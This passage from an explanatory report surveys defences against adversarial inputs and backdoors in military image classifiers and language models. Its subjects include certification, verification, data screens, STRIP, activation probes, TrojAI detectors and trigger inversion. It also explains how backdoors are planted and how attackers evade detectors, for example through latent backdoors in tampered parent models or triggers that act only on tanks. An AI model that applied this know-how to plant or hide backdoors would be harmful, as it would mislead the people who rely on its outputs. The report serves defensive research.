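The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a picture come out as "tank" with probability 0.9 and "car" with probability 0.1. Then

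R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A change of length 0.32 can push the probability of "tank" no lower than 74 per cent and that of "car" no higher than 26 per cent. At length 0.64 the two probabilities could be equal, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In practice, the engineers estimate the probabilities by counting. If the model labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "tank", they can be 99.9 per cent sure that the true probability is at least about 0.87, which shortens the radius to 0.56. They also need 1,000 classifications for each picture, a heavy load for a computer on a drone. More noise would lengthen the radius if the model still labelled the same share of copies "tank", but it also makes the vehicle harder to recognise.

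The certified distance of 0.64 is short. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, moves each value by less than half a step on the 255-step scale. An attack that changes every value by the full 8 steps has a length of about 12. A sheet that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 has a length of 17.3, or 27 times the certified distance.

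So a certificate for a picture of a plain tank does not cover the same tank with a large trigger on its roof. The triggered picture could even get its own certificate for the wrong label, because the proof covers only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct. If a backdoored classifier labels 90 per cent of the triggered picture's noisy copies "car", the formula guarantees that the label will stay "car" for every change shorter than 0.64.

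### What formal verifiers can handle

A formal verifier analyses the network's arithmetic directly, so its proofs do not depend on sampling. The user specifies a range for each input value, and the verifier computes the range each later value can take. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.0. The verifier continues layer by layer to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for "tank" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network will classify every image within the ranges as a tank.

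These ranges grow wider than the true ones as they pass through the layers, because the calculation allows combinations of values that can't occur together. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a certain unit is on and one where it is off, and bounds each separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so large networks take too long to verify.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual contest between such tools. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, including classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The organisers allowed at most six hours per set, which gives 3.6 minutes per problem if a set has 100. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines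 range calculation on graphics processors with splitting, and supports most kinds of layer in use, including those in transformers. Several of its rivals entered only some of the sets. One team has added a method that works better on larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

The army could run a verifier on its 500 test pictures in 30 hours, at 3.6 minutes each, if the classifier was small enough for the tool to finish. The proofs would hold only for those pictures and slightly altered versions of them, not for the new pictures the drone will take of other tanks. Any further fine-tuning by a unit would also invalidate the proofs, because they apply to one exact set of parameters.

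A verifier also cannot easily prove that no trigger exists. The engineers could let the 1,200 values under the sheet vary over their whole range and check whether any combination changes "tank" to "car". But letting the values vary that much would probably make the calculated ranges too wide to prove anything, and the engineers would need to repeat the test for every place where a sheet might go.

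### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop new defences against a wider range of attacks, because existing defences protected only against attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. DARPA's *GARD* also points out that most research at the time concentrated on changes too small to see.

Much of what GARD made public was for testing defences. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a system that runs the same attacks on different defences so that researchers can compare and repeat results. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD's researchers extended. They also used APRICOT, a public collection of physical patch attacks. ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that APRICOT was meant to help them avoid common mistakes in evaluation. This was a useful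 correction to research that had relied on digital changes and on tests that favoured the defender.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek of DARPA told the outlet that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both physical attacks and noise patterns. "State-of-the-art" compares them with other defences but does not show how often they stop an attack. A year later DARPA was looking for contractors to test real equipment under SABER.

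## Anomaly detection in training data and in operation

Engineers using anomaly detection record what is normal for training pictures, inputs or internal activations and flag the exceptions. Unlike adversarial training and formal proofs, this doesn't require them to decide in advance how large a change to resist. A shape painted on a roof is a larger change than either of those two methods can handle.

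### Spectral signatures in training data

Comparing pixels does little to expose poisoned pictures, because clean pictures of cars already differ from one another in thousands of ways. Features are more useful. A network trained on the poisoned data learns to rely on the trigger, which by itself predicts the attacker's label, so the features of triggered pictures move away from those of clean pictures with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a screen on this effect:

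1. Train a network from random starting values on the suspect data.
2. For each label, compute the features of every picture and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures expected, and train a new network on the rest.

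Suppose 20 of the army's 400 "civilian car" pictures really show tanks with a shape on the roof. In the simplified two-feature extractor, the 380 real cars lie around (5, 1) and the 20 tanks around (1, 4), so the average is (4.8, 1.15). The features vary most along the line between the two groups, and each picture's score is its squared distance from the average along that line. A typical poisoned picture is 4.75 away and scores 22.6, while a typical car is 0.25 away and scores 0.06. Engineers who expect at most 20 poisoned pictures remove the 30 with the highest scores and lose 10 good ones. They don't know which label the attacker chose, so they have to remove 30 pictures from each of the five labels, and they lose 130 good pictures in total.

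Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/p, where p is the poisoned share of the label's pictures and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The guarantee requires a squared distance of 120σ² when 5 per cent of the pictures are poisoned, and 600σ² when 1 per cent are. Small amounts of poison are therefore harder to find. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which revisits the method for models of program code, reports attacks that always succeeded even with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

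The team tested the screen on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. One pass of the screen left between 0 and 57 poisoned pictures in the data. Even in the worst case, the attack success rate fell from 74 to 2 per cent after retraining, close to the 1.2 per cent of a network trained only on clean data. The screen also worked when the team merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", where the natural differences between the animals could have hidden the poison. That is encouraging for a class like "artillery pieces", which covers guns that look quite different from each other.

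### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the same features but looks for two groups instead of one direction. They train a network on the suspect data, collect its last hidden layer's values for every picture, and sort them by label. They then compress each picture's values to 10 numbers and run k-means, which splits points into a chosen number of groups, here two, so that each point is closest to its own group's average.

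The algorithm returns two groups even when a class is clean, so the engineers need a further test to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Size.** Clean classes split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30. A poisoned class usually splits according to its share of poison. But one class with 30 per cent poison split 71 to 29, so size alone would not have exposed it.
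- **Separation.** A standard score measures how clearly the groups are separated. It was at least 0.09 for poisoned classes and at most 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- **Reclassification.** The engineers train a new model without the suspect group and let it classify that group. They divide the number of pictures that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

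Suppose the army's engineers retrain the classifier without a suspect group of 20 "cars", and the new classifier labels 18 of them "tank" and 1 "civilian car". The ratio of "civilian car" to "tank" labels is then about 0.06. The engineers can then look at the 20 pictures on one sheet, which takes far less time than checking all 2,000.

Clustering a model's features separated nearly all the poisoned examples from the clean ones in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits got only 59 per cent right. The datasets were easy and heavily poisoned, with poison making up 10 to 33 per cent of the attacked class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally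 Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to natural backdoors, which are patterns that fool a model nobody has tampered with. The separation scores of sets with and without triggered pictures overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than triggered ones.

A poisoning attack can also work without a trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) describes an attack in which the poisoned examples belong to a category the developers never listed but carry the label of a known class. For example, an enemy might add pictures of a new armoured vehicle, labelled "truck", to an army's training data. Clean test pictures would not reveal the attack, because they contain no examples of the new vehicle. The paper's detector examines the trained model and does not need the poisoned data. When it detects an attack, it also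 produces a rough image of the hidden category.

### Features computed by a tampered parent

Both screens depend on features the attacker did not design. Tran and colleagues train their network from random initial values, and Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch the training process or the finished model. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that an attacker who only poisons data can influence what a model learns but not how its parameters encode it. An attacker who supplies the pretrained model chooses the parameters directly.

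With the latent backdoor, for example, the tampered extractor places a triggered tank at (4.8, 1.2), only 0.28 from the centre of the cars. If the attacker also gets such pictures into the army's data with the label "civilian car", a screen that uses the same extractor gives them anomaly scores no higher than those of many real cars. The clustering method also misses them, because they do not form a separate group.

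More often, an attacker who controls the parent model does not need to poison the army's pictures. The screen then correctly finds nothing wrong with any of the 2,000 pictures, but the finished classifier still has a backdoor, inherited from the parent, that screening the pictures cannot detect.

Engineers can make the screen harder to evade by computing the features with one or two unrelated public models, since the attacker would have to tamper with those as well. Training a screening network from scratch eliminates the risk, but 2,000 pictures are too few to produce good features.

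### Distance from familiar inputs

Once the classifier is in use, the engineers can check whether each new picture resembles the ones it was trained on. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features μ_c of each class c and a table Σ that records how much the features vary within classes, separately and together. The anomaly score of a picture x is its distance from the nearest class:

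D(x) = min over c of (g(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. Suppose the first of the two features has a variance of 1 within each class, the second has a variance of 0.25, and they vary independently. Pictures at (7, 1) and (5, 3) are both 2 away from the cars' average of (5, 1). The picture at (7, 1) scores 2²/1 = 4 and the one at (5, 3) scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because cars differ less in the second feature. A threshold of 10 would flag only the picture at (5, 3).

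Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers of a network and set the threshold so that their test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of familiar pictures. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the test flagged 90.9 per cent of pictures from an unrelated collection of scenes, while an earlier method flagged 45.6 per cent. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 95.8 per cent of the adversarial inputs made by one strong method.

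The army's engineers would have to reduce the number of features before using the method, because with 2,048 features and only 2,000 pictures the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. The test is also weak against attacks that target the features themselves, which matter most for transfer learning. A picture of a tank altered so that its features lie 0.42 from those of the cars would pass a test on that layer, although tests on earlier layers might still detect it.

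### STRIP and the effect of disturbing an input

A backdoor trigger usually has to work on many different images, so when it is present, the model's prediction depends hardly at all on the rest of the image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a test. It blends copies of each incoming image with different clean images and classifies the results. The predictions become uncertain if the incoming image is normal, but if it contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's chosen class with high confidence.

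The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If y_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, then

H = the average over the N copies of −(sum over i of y_i × log₂ y_i)

If the model gives a blended copy probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the army's five classes, the entropy is 2.05. If it gives 0.99 for "civilian car" and 0.0025 for each of the others, the entropy is 0.10. The software raises an alarm when the average entropy of a picture's blended copies is below a threshold, which the engineers can set using only clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean pictures had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of them.

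At that false-alarm rate, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered pictures in each of three tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It missed 1.85 per cent for one of two triggers on handwritten digits, slightly above the overall figure of "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract. It also caught a trigger that covered the whole picture. On traffic signs, 10 copies were enough, but they added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond classification.

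Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on seven classes and mostly failed on two others, and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers if the defender has no triggered examples. This gap matters to an army because an enemy who wants to hide tanks needs the shape on the roof to work only on tanks. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), triggers that differ from picture to picture also substantially weaken detectors designed for one fixed pattern.

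*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images, which is possible because the test uses only the model's outputs. With text, for instance, the software can replace random words. But the test takes a lot of computation when the model's answers are long. *STAR* (2026), which describes a detector for language models that reason in steps, says earlier tests are hard to use in live services partly because repeated queries add computation and delay.

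*DetectViT* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in vision transformers, was also designed for speed. These networks have many attention heads, units that each give more weight to some parts of a picture than to others, and the detector measures how much the heads disagree. It needs no blended copies and was the fastest method in all four of the paper's timing tests. One of its signals alone found nearly all triggered pictures from three known attacks that use patches.

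### Linear probes on internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. To build one for a backdoored language model, researchers run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and record the activations at one layer. They average each group and subtract the average without the trigger from the average with it. The result, w, is a direction from normal behaviour towards the backdoor. The score of a new prompt with activations a is the inner product w · a.

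Suppose there are only two activations, which average (2, 1) on triggered prompts and (0, 1.5) on normal ones, so w is their difference, (2, −0.5). A new prompt with activations (1.8, 1.0) scores 3.1, and one with (0.2, 1.4) scores −0.3. A threshold of 1.4, about halfway between the scores of the two averages, separates the two new prompts.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such probes. The experiment was part of TrojAI, a programme that mainly studied how to find backdoors in finished models and was run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The researchers took the first 40 of 209 language models with planted backdoors. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and some models had several backdoors. They trained a probe for every backdoor at every layer and tested it on prompts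 not used in training.

The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993. The gap comes from how the researchers planted the backdoors. The mean was 0.998 when the response always came straight after the trigger in the poisoned training text, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

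That difference in ROC-AUC can mean a large difference in detection. If the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts followed normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.998 would catch about 96 per cent of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, while one with 0.865 would catch about 22 per cent. The published figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the result.

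Most importantly, the researchers knew the trigger. They needed many triggered prompts to compute w, and a defender who had those could simply block the phrase. The experiment shows that a model's activations contain a clear sign of the backdoor, usually by the fourth of 32 layers, but it does not show that anyone could find the sign without knowing what to look for. Reese and colleagues also describe an attempt to do this with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components) trained on ordinary text. They compared one backdoored model with one clean model and could not conclude that any component corresponded to the backdoor. A harmless word produced much the same differences as the trigger.

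### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors usually do best against attacks that were published before them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures defence on less conspicuous poison, with 100 poisoned pictures in a class of about 800. The defence flagged 135 pictures per class. For most pairs of classes tested, none of the flagged pictures was poisoned, and in the best case about half the poisoned pictures were flagged. Picking 135 pictures at random would have found about 17. The test also favoured the defence, because the researchers specified which class to examine.

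Detectors of adversarial inputs have a poor record too. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) cites a study titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*.

Some newer work tests detectors against evasive attacks from the start. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents a detector that examines whole models instead of inputs. Against two attacks designed to avoid detection, it found 87 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. One older method missed both attacks and another missed one. Neither attack was aimed at the new detector, so the result does not show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

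*TED-LaST* (2025) comes closer to that test. It extends an earlier detector by the same team, which tracks how an input's features move relative to those of other inputs from layer to layer, so that it withstands three strategies by which an attacker might adapt. The extension is useful, but it covers only the strategies that the defenders thought of. An army can make adaptation harder by keeping its choice of detector secret and by using several detectors that rely on different signs.

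### Ten triggered pictures among 10,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the army's drones take 10,000 pictures a day, of which 10 show a trigger. A detector that catches 95 per cent of triggered pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones gives

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms;
- 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false alarms.

That makes about 109 alarms, and fewer than one in eleven is real. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate that Lee and colleagues used would produce about 500 false alarms, and only one alarm in 54 would be real.

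The false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be real. The army could not confirm a rate that low with its 500 test pictures, because it would need roughly 3,000 clean pictures without a single alarm to be 95 per cent sure.

The engineers can do better by using what they know about the enemy's aim. If their main worry is tanks being labelled as cars, they can ignore alarms on pictures with any other label. Suppose the classifier labels 2,000 of the day's pictures "civilian car", including all 10 triggered ones. The engineers would then expect about 20 false alarms and 9.5 true ones, so nearly one in three alarms would be real.

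### New terrain, new equipment and seconds to decide

These calculations assume that new clean pictures resemble the ones the engineers used to set the threshold. In war they often won't. Snow, smoke, a new camera or a move to another part of the front changes the features of every picture. If the change moves the average anomaly score one standard deviation towards the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent rises to about 9 per cent. The army then gets about 900 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in a hundred is real.

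An unfamiliar enemy vehicle also sets off the anomaly detector, and analysts would want to see that picture. The distance score doesn't show whether the cause is a new vehicle, fog or an adversarial pattern, so a person has to check the picture. When the system moves to a new area, engineers can reset the threshold using recent pictures from there, but in the first days they have few, and nobody has yet checked them for backdoor triggers.

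At a December 2018 workshop, Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland suggested that many of the problems with adversarial inputs could disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm (National Academies, *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies*, 2019). This is plausible for an analyst sorting reconnaissance pictures at a desk. If each alarm takes ten seconds to check, 109 alarms take 18 minutes, but 900 take two and a half hours.

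An operator watching live video may have only a few seconds to decide whether to trust the label, check the thermal camera or wait. If ten out of eleven alarms are false, an operator who ignores them all is right about 90 per cent of the time. Operators who learn this are likely to ignore the real alarm too. The enemy can encourage this habit by putting odd patterns on worthless objects to set off false alarms.

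When a drone steers itself through the final approach, no operator can respond to an anomaly alarm, so its designers have to decide in advance whether an alarm should make the drone break off. If it breaks off, the enemy can protect a vehicle with anything unusual enough to trigger the detector, but if it carries on, the alarm has no effect.

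## Inspecting a model for backdoors and removing them

Before deployment, engineers can spend days inspecting the downloaded parent model, and later the finished classifier, for backdoors. If they find one at this stage, they don't have to decide what a drone should do about an alarm in its last seconds of flight. A false alarm also does less harm, because they can often choose another public model. But inspection is difficult because they have to look for a trigger they have never seen, in a model that may not have one.

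### TrojAI and its hidden test models

Much of the public evidence about such inspections comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. In its final report, published in January 2026, Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI focused on finished models because many organisations can't see the training data of the models they use. One threat it covered was an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a possible military classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

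Research teams wrote detectors, programs that take a model and return the probability that it contains a backdoor. For each round, NIST, the US standards institute, published some training models and ran the detectors on a secret test set, using its own machines without internet access. In most rounds it also held back another set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. IARPA had the results posted on a public leaderboard.

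By the end, NIST and its partners had built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, detected objects, processed text, controlled agents in simple games and recognised malware. Only 194, about 1 per cent, were in the rounds for large language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion parameters. There is therefore the least evidence about large language models, which armies would find the hardest kind to replace.

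The programme eventually chose ROC-AUC as its main score for detectors, applied here to whole models instead of prompts. NIST also tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial inputs, because detectors kept flagging ordinary errors as backdoors. The army's classifier mislabels 8 per cent of clean pictures, so it could cause more false alarms than these test models did.

### Weight analysis

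Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the model on a single picture. It has four steps:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Summarise each layer's weights in a few numbers, such as the smallest and largest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of inputs.
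3. Train an ordinary classifier on these numbers to separate the backdoored models from the clean ones.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

Suppose the largest singular value of one layer averages 4.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A value of 4.9 in a suspect model would be 4.5 standard deviations above the average, which is a strong warning sign. If the attacker spread the backdoor over so many weights that the value rose only to 4.1, it would be useless for detection, and the classifier would have to find a pattern across many layers.

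One team in the programme, from the International Computer Science Institute in California, applied this method to seven rounds. The table lists the rounds by average model file size, calculated by dividing the total size of each round's models by their number.

| What the models did | Average size (MB) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise malware in PDF files | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Play a simple navigation game | 0.3 | 0.99 |
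| Recognise malware in Android apps | 8 | 0.99 |
| Recognise malicious network traffic | 61 | 0.72 |
| Play a navigation game with random obstacles | 69 | 0.95 |
| Detect objects in pictures | 295 | 0.75 |
| Answer questions about a text | 572 | 0.95 |

The detector did best on the smallest models. In a separate test that kept the dataset and trigger type the same, its accuracy fell as model size increased. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network has spare weights, so an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the detector scored 0.95 on the question-answering models, which were the largest in the table.

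Backdoors are probably also harder to detect when the clean models differ widely from one another, because the small difference a backdoor makes is then easy to miss. A second method, which feeds selected weights directly into a simple classifier, scored 0.96 on an earlier object-detection round with two network designs and one dataset. On the round in the table, which mixed designs and datasets, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

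The army would first need a collection of models to train its detector on. NIST's image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a powerful graphics card, so 120 of them, a typical number for a later round, would take 600 to 1,200 hours. An army could spare that much computing time, but its detector would learn only from the kinds of backdoor its own engineers had thought to plant. The engineers should also inspect a model before they compress it to fit a drone's computer, because compression can change the weights in ways that look like a backdoor or hide one.

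A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a quicker test that needs no such collection. If a trigger makes the model assign every kind of picture to one class, the last layer has to map a very wide range of features to that class, which tends to leave unusually large positive weights in the class's row. The engineers can add up each row and apply a standard statistical test for a single outlier, which divides the gap between the suspect sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the sums. With row sums of 10.0, 10.4, 11.1, 11.8 and 19.0, the result is 7.2 / 9.0 = 0.80, which is above the 0.71 threshold for an outlier among five values at the 95 per cent level.

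This test is poorly suited to transfer learning. The army discards the parent model's last layer and trains a new one on clean pictures, so the attacker never sets the row of weights for "civilian car". A latent backdoor makes the earlier layers produce features for a tank with the trigger that resemble those of real cars, so the new layer can classify the tank as a car without having any unusual weights.

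### Subtracting a clean copy of the source

A fine-tuned model is easier to inspect if the engineers also have a clean copy of the model it came from, because they can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine only what changed. Reese and colleagues report that this made detecting backdoors significantly easier when many models came from a single source. NIST therefore trained models from random starting values wherever it could, to make the test harder.

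With the method that uses selected weights, subtracting a clean copy raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models, from 0.90 to 0.96 on the simpler object-detection round, and from 0.97 to 0.99 on an image-classification round. It made no difference on the two navigation games, and on the mixed object-detection round the score fell from 0.55 to 0.52. In these last three rounds, the scores were either already fairly high or close to chance.

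Models that share a source also keep their neurons in the same order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the network's weights without changing its answers, so two networks trained from different random starting values can't be compared weight by weight. On one set of handwritten-digit classifiers trained this way, the method scored only 0.54, and on traffic-sign classifiers 0.44. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting discards the weights' positions, and on ResNet models fine-tuned from a public source it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

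If an attacker modifies a well-known model and uploads the result, engineers can download the original from its publisher and compare the two. An attack like the one on Qwen's memory component, which changed 0.019 per cent of the parameters, would show up as a short list of altered values in one part of the model. If the uploader had fine-tuned every layer, nearly all the values would differ, and engineers would need a detector to assess whether the changes looked malicious.

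Subtracting the parent model's weights from the fine-tuned model's does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the parent, because both models contain it. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the untampered original, an attacker changes it to 0.50, and the army's fine-tuning moves it to 0.53. The weight has changed by 0.03 from the tampered parent, which looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but by 0.33 from the original.

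The engineers then need an older copy without the backdoor, which may not exist. If the publisher trained the model on poisoned data from the beginning, every copy has the backdoor. The engineers could use an unrelated public model as the reference, but its neurons would be in a different order, which brings back the problem with the digit and traffic-sign classifiers. The comparison therefore works well only against tampering that happened after publication.

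### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the answer. The engineers pick a class and search for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for many different pictures. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, describes a trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered picture is

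x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

and the search minimises

the average over x of L(x′, chosen class) + λ × (sum of all the values in m)

The first term is small when the model gives the chosen answer, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The software adjusts m and p by gradient descent and repeats the search for every class. Making a clean model classify tanks, trucks and guns as cars should require changing a large part of each picture, whereas a small patch is enough in a backdoored model.

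The engineers then compare the sizes of the masks across classes. Suppose the masks for the army's five classes cover 6,100 pixels for "tank", 5,600 for "armoured personnel carrier", 6,400 for "artillery", 5,900 for "truck" and 400 for "civilian car". The median is 5,900, and the typical distance from it (the median of the five distances) is 300. The mask for "civilian car" is 5,500 pixels below the median, about 18 times the typical distance, so the engineers would suspect a backdoor that makes the model label other vehicles as civilian cars.

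STRIP, the test that blends pictures, has trouble with triggers that work only on tanks. Trigger inversion can deal with them by searching each pair of classes separately, starting from pictures of tanks alone. Five classes make 20 ordered pairs, which is manageable, but the 1,000 classes of a typical public parent make 999,000. K-Arm saves time by repeatedly choosing the most promising class to work on, and it cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with older methods. Other classes can still be chosen later, which matters because the attacker's class may not look promising at first. In one TrojAI model it had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round, so a program that discarded classes too early would have missed it.

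For object detectors the search is even harder, because the model considers many boxes in each picture. Existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but one round had a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a method built for object detectors, took a few hundred seconds and scored 0.93 on the mixed round, where weight analysis scored 0.75. This is the programme's clearest direct comparison between the two approaches. On the navigation games, one team scored 1.00. The report describes its work under trigger inversion, but its method mainly measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's decisions and did not reconstruct a trigger.

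Engineers can also check the result of inversion by pasting a recovered patch onto new pictures to see whether it works, whereas weight analysis gives them only a probability. People can't always tell what a recovered trigger represents. In a 2024 competition, survey participants chose one of eight descriptions for each recovered trigger. For one team's reconstructions, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5 per cent recognised a trigger that gave the whole picture the texture of elephant skin.

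With transfer learning, the engineers have to choose when to search for a backdoor. If the public parent has no class for civilian cars, they cannot search for a patch that produces the answer "civilian car" until they have added and trained their own last layer. That would also be the better time to look for a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. On the parent alone, they could look for a small patch that gives very different pictures nearly the same features, since a latent backdoor has to do this whatever the class is called.

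### Language models and the attacker's answer

Searching for a backdoor's trigger is harder in text than in images because words can't change gradually as pixel values can. Some methods get round this by replacing each unknown word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then adjusting the weights until one word dominates. This worked for models that classify text, but an unknown 20-word phrase in a large language model has far too many possible combinations to search.

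BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, looks for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to give a fixed response tends to continue it once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore starts the answers to many ordinary prompts with the same candidate word, and flags the model if it continues with the same text, with high probability, whatever the prompt. One of the planted responses was "Michael! He is the best!". After "Michael", a backdoored model would keep producing the rest of the slogan, while a clean model's continuation would depend on the question.

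In tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. It also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's first round for large language models and, unchanged, in a revised version of that round. But the round had only 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, a perfect score means that BAIT ranked 36 pairs of models correctly, which a detector that makes occasional mistakes could also do.

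The method relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response. If a backdoor makes a staff assistant write insecure code, or give a misleading summary of whatever report it receives, there is no single sentence for the program to find. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract topic or the context of a conversation.

### Clean models that look backdoored

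A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. If most of the army's pictures of civilian cars show a paved road, the classifier may learn to associate asphalt with cars, and a grey sheet beside a tank might then make it classify the tank as a civilian car. The final report calls such weaknesses natural trojans. An enemy who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger, so the engineers would want to know about it. But finding one does not show that anybody tampered with the parent model.

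To find out how often natural backdoors might confuse detectors, the evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. In several rounds they tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, and sometimes many of them shared a training dataset. The evaluators had not yet shown that these models contained natural backdoors, and some may instead have been of a kind that the detectors handled badly.

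A method called Ex-Ray tries to separate the two cases. It finds which internal features distinguish, say, real tanks from real cars, and then which features the recovered trigger changes when it turns a tank into a car. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably imitates natural differences between the classes; otherwise, somebody probably planted it. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one older scanner by 17 to 41 per cent. The check would be less useful against a latent backdoor, whose trigger deliberately imitates those natural differences.

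### New models, weaker backdoors and better-informed attackers

Detectors that scored well in one round often did not do so in the next. When the evaluators ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models, one team's December 2020 entries did well on that round and poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's entries became more general over time. Many detectors also did better on the published training models than on hidden ones, although the evaluators saw no sign that teams had tuned their programs to the hidden test set. Aerial pictures of military vehicles would in effect be another new round, so the army would have to test any detector on its own clean and backdoored classifiers.

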